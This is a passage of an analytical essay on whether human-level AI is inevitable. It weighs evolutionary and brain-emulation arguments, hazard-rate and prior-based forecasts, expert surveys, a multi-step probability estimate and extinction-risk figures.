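These cases are evidence against the idea that evolving a chimpanzee's abilities from a worm's nervous system required extraordinary luck, but they leave open whether other steps towards human intelligence did. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons evolved only once, so that step could have been extremely unlikely. A crow's brain might also work in a way that could never develop into a human-level one, just as a chess program plays superbly but cannot easily learn to do anything else. *Embodied cognitive evolution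 and the limits of convergence* questions the view of brains as "onboard computers" that differ mainly in power and can operate apart from the senses and the body. If it is right, a clever crow and a clever ape may have less in common than their test results suggest.

Shulman and Bostrom think the absence of other living species at human level is only weak evidence that the last stretch of evolution to human-level intelligence is hard. Humans took over the niche of the dominant tool-user and drove many species extinct, including, they say, all the other hominids. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, an intelligent species will usually find itself alone, even where intelligence evolves easily.

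The timing of our evolution also suggests that intelligence does not evolve easily, as the physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983. Life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Earth will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all. If intelligence typically took much less than 4 billion years to evolve, we would probably have appeared much earlier. So the typical time is either close to the habitable period, which would be a coincidence, or far longer, in which case most planets like ours never produce intelligent life.

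The same timing also limits how much luck could have been involved. A hard step is one that is "against the odds within the allowed time", as Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), puts it. If n such steps have to happen in sequence, the chance of completing them all within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that succeed within the habitable period T, the share that have succeeded by time t is therefore

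(t / T)ⁿ.

With t at 4.5 billion years and T at 5.6 billion, seven hard steps give a share of a little over 20 percent, close to the 21 percent that the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With 20 hard steps, the share falls to about 1 percent, and with 100 it is below one in a billion. If there had been hundreds of hard steps, we should expect to have arrived just before the Earth became uninhabitable, rather than a billion years earlier. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that there was very probably no more than one hard step in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

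The model allows for dead ends. Perhaps some kind of nervous system evolves quickly on most planets and crowds out its rivals, but only a few kinds can develop into human-level brains. Engineers could get stuck in a similar way, although they can abandon a poor design more easily than evolution can. Researchers also dispute whether hard steps exist. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the model's basic assumptions and concludes that something like humans was a more probable outcome than Carter thought, though it doesn't call *Homo sapiens* inevitable. If so, the evolution argument is stronger, because the less luck evolution needed, the better it indicates how hard the problem is.

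Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not severely weaken the argument. The Self-Indication Assumption supports the argument strongly, while the Self-Sampling Assumption gives it mixed, perhaps moderate, support. Their conclusion seems about right for brains, where crows and octopuses are real evidence, but rather generous for the origin of life and of neurons, where there is hardly any. The lack of evidence about the origin of life matters less because engineers do not have to repeat it. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers accepted that the doubts were serious enough to rely mainly on the argument from emulation and give evolution a secondary role.

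### The emulation argument

To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers reasons as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. An emulation of a human brain would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

By "machine" Chalmers means a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. The heart and the liver are machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. An emulation of a brain would count as AI almost by definition, since it would behave roughly as the original person does. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone here, so he sets aside whether the emulation would also be conscious.

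Several philosophers and scientists have denied that a computer could do what the brain does. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal mathematical systems, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but he points out that his own argument does not require the brain to be a computer. If Penrose is right, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same quantum processes. Someone has to reject Chalmers's conclusion only if they think that human thought depends on something outside nature, or on something natural that nobody could ever reproduce.

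The premise that people will become able to emulate a brain is more open to doubt. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, as Awret (2012) notes in his *Introduction* to the commentaries on Chalmers's paper. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejects the premise too, and Francis Heylighen, a researcher in cybernetics, holds that a brain is inseparable from its immediate environment. Landgrebe and Smith also object that nobody could ever measure the state of 10²⁶ particles.

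Chalmers's definition of emulation partly answers this, because it requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. If the position of every particle makes no difference to how a person reasons, the emulation can leave the particles out. People stay recognisably themselves after a cup of coffee or a poor night's sleep, which suggests that much of the detail doesn't matter. Engineers could also simulate the environment, or give the emulation a robot body. In his reply, Chalmers expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by 2100. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside the brain, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He concedes that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

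They are guesses, and how much detail an emulation needs is an empirical question. Still, anyone who thinks human-level AI will never come, even if research continues undisturbed, has to explain why people would never manage to copy the brain, which is a finite physical object. The brain's complexity is a good explanation for why they might not manage it in the next fifty years, but a much weaker one for the next five thousand.

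If running an emulation cost a thousand times as much as employing the person it copied, it would be AI in Chalmers's sense but too expensive to count as HLMI, or as AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The emulation argument therefore supports the conditional claim for the weaker definitions, and for the others only if the cost eventually comes down.

### The Technological Completion Conjecture

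Both of Chalmers's arguments are about intelligence, while Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture covers technology in general. Bostrom proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will eventually have "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

The condition that development does not cease applies to research as a whole. If every government moved its AI funding to medicine, development would continue, so Bostrom would still expect AI eventually, perhaps because brain scanners built for hospitals had made it much easier. If a war permanently ended organised research everywhere, the condition would be false and the conjecture would imply nothing about AI. The conjecture also implies nothing about use, since a civilisation that can build human-level machines but leaves them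 switched off has still obtained the capability.

The words "important" and "basic" matter too. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* leaves them out and extends the claim to every capability that the laws of physics allow. That version is almost certainly false, because there are countless trivial capabilities that nobody will ever bother to acquire, such as carving a particular sentence on a particular asteroid.

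Bostrom denies that his conjecture is a tautology, but a defender could easily turn it into one. If research were still going on in the year 12000 and nobody had built human-level AI, she could say that it must have been impossible, that development had "effectively" ceased, or that ten thousand years is not long enough. If she always allows herself one of these replies, nothing could count against the conjecture, and we could learn nothing about the future from it.

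The conjecture stays empirical only if its terms are defined in advance. Bostrom defines "possible" as consistent with physical laws and material constraints, whether or not anyone ever manages to build the thing. One could also define "effectively cease", for instance by saying that development has ceased once research spending has stayed below a certain level for a century. The conjecture is then a substantial claim that no important possible technology is permanently too hard to develop or permanently neglected. It has no deadline, so no finite stretch of history could refute it, but there can still be better or worse reasons to believe it.

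Bostrom's main reason is that most difficulties only cause delay. If a technology requires a thousand hard steps, and people can manage each of them, it will take a long time but will arrive. Only a special kind of difficulty could block a technology for ever. For example, the technology might require an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, and that engineers could neither reach by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued that software in general has hit roughly this sort of complexity barrier.

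AI does not look like a technology of that kind. Neural networks tolerate errors well, and training improves them gradually by trial and error. A half-trained model already does something, so engineers can test it and see what to change. Emulation is perhaps more vulnerable, because half an emulated brain may do nothing useful. But to prevent human-level AI, a complexity barrier would have to block every route to it, including routes nobody has thought of yet. This is a good reason to think the conjecture is probably true of AI, but it doesn't provide the certainty that conditional inevitability requires.

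### Whether any progress is enough

The popular version of the argument drops most of these qualifications. In his June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris asks the audience to imagine two doors. Behind one, people permanently stop improving intelligent machines, which Harris thinks only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact could cause. Behind the other, people keep improving the machines every year and eventually build some that are smarter than humans.

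Harris's argument makes three assumptions: intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, people will continue to improve their machines, and human beings are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, summarised the talk by saying that anyone who accepts these assumptions must recognise that superintelligent AI is inevitable. But Harris says that we will build general intelligence "unless we are interrupted". *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), published a year earlier, made a similar exception in case we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way. His conclusion is therefore conditional, like Chalmers's, but he mentions fewer things that could prevent the outcome. He says there is "no brake to pull", and so gives no weight to the possibility that people might choose to stop.

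The boldest part of his argument is that speed makes no difference, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". This is a mistake. Progress can continue for ever and never reach a given level. Suppose machines now score 60 on some scale on which people score 100. Next year they gain 2 points, and in every later year they gain 90 percent of what they gained the year before. The total gain is

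2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20,

so the machines improve every single year and never get past 80. Nothing has interrupted them, and all three of Harris's assumptions could be true.

Even without a ceiling, the speed of progress can matter a great deal. If the yearly gains were 2, then 2/2, then 2/3, then 2/4 and so on, the total would grow without limit and the machines would certainly reach 100, but it would take them about 270 million years.

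The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a similar objection to Chalmers's later argument that machines above human level would lead to machines far above it. He pointed out that a series of ever-smaller improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers could answer that his argument rules this out by specifying a minimum size for each improvement. One can still doubt that every improvement will be that large, but the argument is valid. Harris specifies no minimum, so his argument doesn't rule out improvements that shrink towards a limit.

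Harris could try to fill this gap by pointing to the brain, which proves that matter can reach human level. No law of physics, then, sets a ceiling below that level, but a particular method might still have one. Propeller aircraft got faster for decades but levelled off below the speed of sound, and aviation passed it only with rockets and jets. "Continuing to improve our machines" may include inventing the equivalent of the jet engine, but then Harris can no longer claim that any progress is enough. He has to claim that people will keep finding new methods until one works, which is Bostrom's conjecture applied to AI.

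## How likely arrival is, and whether time makes it certain

Continuing to look for new methods makes human-level machine intelligence certain only if it is possible, the search never ends, and the chance of success does not fall too fast. The same is true of buying a lottery ticket every week. The buyer is sure to win eventually if the lottery never closes and the odds do not worsen too fast, but no number of tickets can win a draw that has no prize. Simple probability theory shows how much these conditions matter.

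### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate for human-level machine intelligence is 2% every year. The chance that it has not arrived is then 98% after one year, about 96% (0.98²) after two years, about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) after a century, and about 0.004% after 500 years. This chance never reaches zero, but it gets arbitrarily close, so the chance that human-level machine intelligence eventually arrives is 100%.

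The rate need not stay the same. If it is h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the chance of getting through all the years without arrival is (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) and so on. When h is small, 1 − h is almost exactly e⁻ʰ, and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. So

chance of arrival = 1 − exp(−H),

where H is the sum of the hazard over all time. If H is infinite, arrival is certain. If H is finite, however large, there is some chance that it never happens.

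A constant hazard adds up to infinity, but a shrinking one may not. Suppose the hazard starts at 2% and loses 2% of its value each year, perhaps because researchers try the most promising ideas first. Then

H = 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.98² + … = 0.02 / 0.02 = 1,

and the chance of arrival is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. Success is possible in every single year, yet there is a 37% chance that it never comes.

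A hazard can also shrink towards zero so slowly that its sum is still infinite. One example is a hazard of 0.02 / (1 + 0.02t) after t years, which halves in the first 50 years but takes another 100 to halve again.

| Hazard rate | Arrival within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year for ever | 64% | 87% | Over 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.02 / (1 + 0.02t) | 51% | 67% | 95% | 100% |
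| 2%, shrinking by 2% a year | 47% | 58% | 63% | 63% |

The two shrinking hazards give almost the same chance of arrival within 50 years, though only one makes arrival certain in the long run. We could therefore hardly tell them apart after 50 years of experience. AI research is about 70 years old, far too short a record to show that success must come eventually.

The hazard may well be rising now, because companies are spending more and AI systems are helping with AI research. A few decades of high hazard can bring the chance of arrival very close to 100%. For example, a hazard of 25% a year for 20 years gives an H of 5 and a 99.3% chance of arrival. That is close enough to certainty for almost any practical purpose, but it would still not make arrival inevitable.

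### When something can end the attempts

So far nothing has been able to stop the research for good. Now suppose that each year there is a chance a of arrival and a chance b of an event that permanently ends all attempts, such as human extinction. If both rates are constant, the chance that arrival comes first is

a / (a + b).

With a at 2% and b at 0.1%, arrival is always 20 times as likely as the end of the attempts to happen next, so it comes first in 20 cases out of 21, or 95%. This chance depends on the ratio of the two hazards. If the hazard of arrival were only 0.2% a year and b stayed the same, the chance would fall to 67%. The 0.1% is only an illustration, since published estimates of the risk of extinction vary.

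This formula shows how the two claims of inevitability differ. Conditional inevitability assumes that science continues, which sets b to zero and makes the fraction equal to 1. Unconditional inevitability requires that b actually be zero, or at least fall to zero before science stops, and nobody can guarantee that.

The danger may still matter less than whether the hazard of arrival shrinks. If the hazard starts at 2% a year and shrinks by 2% a year, the shrinkage alone lowers the chance of eventual arrival from 100% to 63%. Adding a constant danger of 0.1% a year lowers it only a little further, to about 61%.

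Landgrebe and Smith maintain that human-level machine intelligence cannot be built at all. Someone who gives this a 10% chance of being true should multiply the 95% by 0.9, which leaves about 86%. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, the hazard is zero in every year, so waiting longer doesn't make arrival more likely, and each year without success is slight evidence for their view.

### How Laplace's rule assumes success

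Nobody knows the real hazard rate, so forecasters have to start from some assumption about it. An apparently modest one comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of N days so far. The share of days with a sunrise is 100%, but after three days that would be absurdly confident. Laplace supposed instead that every day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise and that, before any evidence, all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After N sunrises the chance of another is then

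(N + 1) / (N + 2),

as if the observer had already seen one day with a sunrise and one without.

In the case of AI, a year without AGI takes the place of the sunrise. Counting from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, there have been 70 such years. The chance of another is 71/72, the chance of one more after that is 72/73, and so on. There are 74 years from now to 2100, and the chance that all of them pass without success is

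71/72 × 72/73 × … × 144/145 = 71/145,

or 49%, because all the numbers in between cancel. The chance of AGI by 2100 is therefore 51%. Over the next m years the chance of continued failure is 71 / (71 + m), which is about 7% for 1,000 years and under 1% for 10,000. It falls to zero as m grows. Someone who claimed to know nothing about AI has ended up certain that AGI will come.

That certainty comes from the starting assumption of Laplace's rule, before any evidence is counted. The rule spreads belief evenly over all values between 0 and 1 for p, the chance of success. Any single value therefore gets a probability of zero, including p = 0, the case where success is impossible. If inventors had failed to build a perpetual-motion machine for 800 years, the rule would give them an even chance of success in the next 801 years and certainty in the long run, though the laws of physics forbid such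 a machine.

### Semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule also does badly in the short run. It implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance in their first year, and a 91% chance in their first ten, of building AGI, which here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If each month counts as a separate attempt, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, though nothing about the research has changed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out these faults and offers a more flexible rule. Davidson imagines someone who has been in isolation since 1956 and hears only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet.

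The rule has four inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success at the first attempt. The others are the date when serious attempts began, what counts as one attempt, and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success at the next attempt is

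1 / (N + n/v).

In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), 100 failures reduce the chance from 1/100 to 1/200 if the forecaster starts with one virtual success. With ten virtual successes, the same failures reduce it only to 1/110, because the forecaster was surer of the original figure.

Davidson chooses a first-trial probability by looking at how long comparable achievements took, such as ambitious technologies that a whole scientific field was trying to build, or proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. These comparisons give a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 a year, with 1/300 as the central figure. The choice of comparisons is highly subjective, as Davidson admits, and it affects the result more than anything else.

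With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and 70 failed years, the chance that AGI does not arrive in the next m years is 369 / (369 + m). The chance of AGI by 2100 is then 17%, compared with 51% under Laplace's rule. As under Laplace's rule, the chance of failure approaches zero as m grows, so a lower first-trial probability makes the wait longer without making eventual success any less certain.

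Davidson recognises this and deals with it by giving some weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. Each failed year then increases that weight, by an amount that depends on how much one expected success. Suppose the weight was 20% in 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of no AGI by 2020 was 82% if AGI was possible and 100% if it was not, so by 2020 the weight on impossibility should be

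0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82) ≈ 23%.

With Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, the same calculation gives 94%. Anyone who believed in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within a year should have concluded long ago that it was impossible, which is a good reason to prefer the lower figures.

The central version of the model starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this would have grown to about 12% by 2026, leaving about an 88% chance that AGI ever arrives if research continues without end. But the 88% comes almost entirely from the initial 10%, which Davidson chose by intuition. The model is a sensible way to spread the chance of success over the years, but it can't be used to determine the total.

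Counting attempts by calendar year also ignores the growth of the field. Davidson therefore tries defining an attempt as a 1% increase in the total work researchers have done, or as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Both have grown fast, so these definitions give more attempts in the same period. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computation. The combined estimate is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

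These estimates deliberately leave out evidence about how close AI is to human level. In 2021 Davidson thought this evidence would lower the near-term figures, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today it would surely raise them. Machines now prove research-level theorems, which is a reason to expect AGI a good deal sooner than the estimates suggest. The semi-informative prior is best treated as a starting point that the last five years have made out of date, at least for dates in this century.

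### What the expert surveys measured

Unlike the person in isolation, experts know what AI can do. Their forecasts rest on different assumptions, and the organisers differed in how they handled people who answered "never".

| Forecast | Even chance of arrival by | Assumes science continues? | Treatment of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll of 2012–2013 | 2040 | Yes | Left out of the averages |
| HLMI, survey of 2023 | 2047 | Yes | Entered as 100 million years |
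| Full automation of labor, survey of 2023 | 2116 | No | Entered as 100 million years |
| AGI, panel of 2026 | Late 2050s, by interpolation | No | Not separated from "after 2100" |

In 2012–2013, Müller and Bostrom approached 549 people for a poll and got 170 replies. They asked for the years by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". For the 10% mark, 1.2% ticked "never", as did 4.1% for the 50% mark and 16.5% for the 90% mark. The 28 people who ticked it for the 90% mark did not necessarily think that such machines would never come. Someone who is 85% sure that they will come eventually should also tick "never" there, because her probability will never reach 90%.

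Still, all 28 rejected conditional inevitability, since anyone who thinks arrival is certain if science continues must expect the chance to pass 90% at some point. It is impossible to tell how many of the others rejected it, because someone who gave 2075 for the 90% mark might have been certain that human-level machine intelligence would eventually arrive, or might have thought there would always be a 10% chance that it never would.

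Leaving out the "never" answers also makes the published dates earlier. The median year for a 90% chance was 2075 among the 142 people who named a year. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median for the whole group is at about the 60th percentile of those 142 answers, which would be later than 2075. The effect on the date for a 50% chance is much smaller.

Some respondents seem not to have taken every question literally. When asked which research approaches would contribute most, 17.8%, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only two respondents thought the chance of human-level machine intelligence would never reach 10%. Most of the 30 must therefore have named a year by which it had a 10% chance of arriving, even though they had said no method would ever contribute to it.

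The people who declined to answer may have been more sceptical. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused because he thought the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed a random selection of people who had not replied. They got only three more answers, which gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates. They also report a 2006 poll at a Dartmouth conference, where 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Participants may have taken that wording to include consciousness or emotion, which a test based on professions leaves out. Opinion may also have changed, or different sorts of people may have attended.

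Grace and colleagues had a much larger sample, but their method builds in eventual certainty, much as Laplace's rule does. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Every gamma distribution eventually rises to 100%, so none can represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never come. Entering "never" as 100 million years records her as expecting an extremely long wait instead. This probably makes little difference to the date of 2047, but the combined curve would approach 100% even if every respondent thought HLMI might be impossible.

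The dates also depend on how the question is asked. The half of respondents who were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance put an even chance 17 years away, while the half who were asked for the chance of HLMI by a given year put it 34 years away. The question about full automation came after questions about particular jobs, including one the respondent expected to be among the last machines could take over. Thinking about that job first may have made full automation seem further off. In Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, the date for an even chance of full automation was 2164, which is 48 years later than the estimate from the following year's survey.

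In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The institute then asked those who imagined that this would happen to say when. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

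The experts' even chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, which they gave only an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so an even chance comes somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers do not strictly multiply.

The question is about the panel's future opinion. A system that its makers kept to themselves would not count, and the panellists might disagree about whether a system on sale qualifies, as people now disagree about GPT-6 Astra. They could also agree too early because of impressive demonstrations. One can eventually check whether the panel agrees, but its agreement measures AGI only as well as the panel can recognise it.

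The other 20% therefore covers several different outcomes. AGI might arrive in 2130, or never, or it might exist in 2090 without convincing most of the panel. A war might have ended AI research, since the question did not tell respondents to assume that science continues. So 80% is not an estimate of the chance that AGI will ever arrive. A panellist who was sure that it would arrive eventually could have answered 80%, and so could one who thought there was a 20% chance that it was impossible.

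If anything, the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. When the survey opened, the best model could do software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, by METR's measure. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. (Huxiu gives 70 minutes for Astra, a later model, which is hard to reconcile with METR's figure unless the two come from different sets of tasks.) One quick jump is weak evidence about 2100, but it is a reason not to assume the panel's dates are too early.

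### Ten steps multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reach a far lower figure than any of these surveys. They wrote it for an essay contest whose judges gave AGI a 10% to 45% chance by 2043. Both thought, however, that AGI was possible and likely to come at some point, and Sanders worked at OpenAI.

Their definition of transformative AGI is demanding. The AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and be in use on a large scale. They list ten conditions that must all be met by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have been met.

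| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
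| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The five technical steps alone multiply to about 1.1%, and the five chances of avoiding derailment multiply to 38%. The war estimate is based mainly on the possibility that China might invade Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's AI chips, and that a country about to lose its power to a rival's AGI might attack. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a severe depression happens about once in 200 years, which gives a 10% chance over 20 years, and that it would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI past 2043. The chance that a depression derails AGI is therefore 5%.

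Multiplying many probabilities tends to give a small result even when each one looks high. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit such a method is "almost fated to produce low odds". The method is fair if every step is necessary and each probability takes full account of the steps before it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe their estimate meets both conditions.

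The main objection to multiplying many probabilities together is that forecasters tend to undercount the alternative ways to complete each step. Suppose a project has five steps, and each step can be completed in three independent ways, each with a 40% chance of working. A forecaster who considers only the most obvious way will put the project's chance of success at 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But the chance that at least one of the three ways works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, which raises the chance of completing all five steps to about 30%.

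Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they chose generic steps, which do not depend on any particular algorithm. This is partly convincing, because AGI that does most of the world's work will need a lot of chips, however it works inside. The requirement to learn faster than people is more doubtful. A system that learned slowly could still do most jobs if its makers trained it once and copied it, and systems that were good at research could help find faster ways of learning. Success at one step can also make up for difficulty at another. For example, very efficient algorithms would reduce both running costs and the number of chips needed.

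The lowest estimate, the 16% for running costs, depends on how much computation a human brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Davidson uses a median estimate of 10¹⁵ from a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith, which is at least 100,000 times lower. If the lower figure is right, the gap in efficiency between brains and chips largely disappears. Raising the cost step to 90% for this reason would increase the final answer from 0.4% to about 2.2%. Raising the chips step to 90% as well would bring it to 4.4%, and doing the same for fast learning would bring it to nearly 10%, the bottom of the judges' range. These three estimates therefore account for a large part of the disagreement.

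Treating AGI as a series of separate achievements does not always produce a tiny probability. Davidson divided the work into independent parts while keeping the chance of success in the first century of research fixed, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 6.9% with 100. With many parts, success is very unlikely in the early decades, so more of the fixed total falls in the later ones. Davidson makes no assumption about how many parts remain, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat nearly all of their steps as still to be done, which was reasonable in 2023. Since then, Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 has shown some progress on the second step, though only in small games.

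Even if the 0.4% figure for 2043 was right, it would not count against eventual arrival. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect much higher probabilities for later dates, and most of the derailments they describe would only delay arrival. A war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips for ten years, which could easily rule out transformative AGI by 2043. But if the hazard of arrival then returned to 2% a year and stayed there, the chance of arrival in the long run would still be 100%. If human-level machines are possible, they could fail to ever arrive only if something stopped the research permanently or made the hazard shrink fast enough.

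## Whether humanity will last long enough

Extinction would stop the research permanently, as would a collapse from which technical civilisation never recovered. Both are defeaters in Chalmers's sense, and how much they matter depends on how likely they are in a given year and on how many years human-level machine intelligence takes to develop. Lesser disasters, including most of the wars, pandemics and depressions that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered, would only delay it.

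### Natural extinction

Nobody can work out how often humanity dies out by counting past cases, because there are none. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start instead from how long the species has survived. If the yearly risk of natural extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion, so the real rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 14,000 the chance is about one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it is one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain upper limit and 1 in 87,000 as a likely one. When they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the likely limit falls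 to 1 in 870,000. The method also covers natural dangers that nobody has identified yet, since our ancestors lived with those too.

One objection is that only a species that has survived can look back on its survival, a selection effect that also applies to the evolution argument. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort the result. If species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years but took a million years to develop science, nearly all of them would die out first. The few that did develop science would have done so unusually fast, within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a short history. Our history of 200,000 years is therefore good evidence that the risk is low, even though we had to survive to ask about it. In the simplest model, correcting for the selection effect raises the limits on the risk by less than a factor of two.

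The argument fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years, however lucky the species is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Other evidence fits a low extinction rate. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years, and asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years.

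These limits apply only to dangers that are no worse now than they were for our ancestors. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the estimate ignores the fragility of modern civilisation. Foragers might live through a volcanic winter that would starve a city. Our ancestors also had no nuclear weapons. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, then by his estimate the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the nearly certain limit on the natural rate.

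### Dangers of our own making

Human-made dangers have no long history to measure, so estimates of their risk are judgements. The best-known list of estimates is in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who also worked on the study of natural extinction. Ord estimates the chance that an "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, will happen within 100 years. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that this includes unrecoverable collapse or dystopia as well as extinction.

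The other main source is a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, compares many of the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
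| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | No separate figure |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | No separate figure |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Other known human-made dangers | 2% | No separate figure |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 3.3% | No separate figure |
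| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% |

Ord considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters consider nuclear war about 7 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. Ord's wider definition and slightly later deadline explain some of the gap, but they can hardly account for a 330-fold difference between the estimates for engineered pandemics. He says each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, a range that MichaelA finds surprisingly precise for such a subject. *Critical review of The Precipice* quotes Ord's warning that his total is very sensitive to the few largest risks, which are among the least understood.

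The tournament's experts gave a median 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, higher than the superforecasters' estimate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute hoped the two groups would learn from each other and paid people for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

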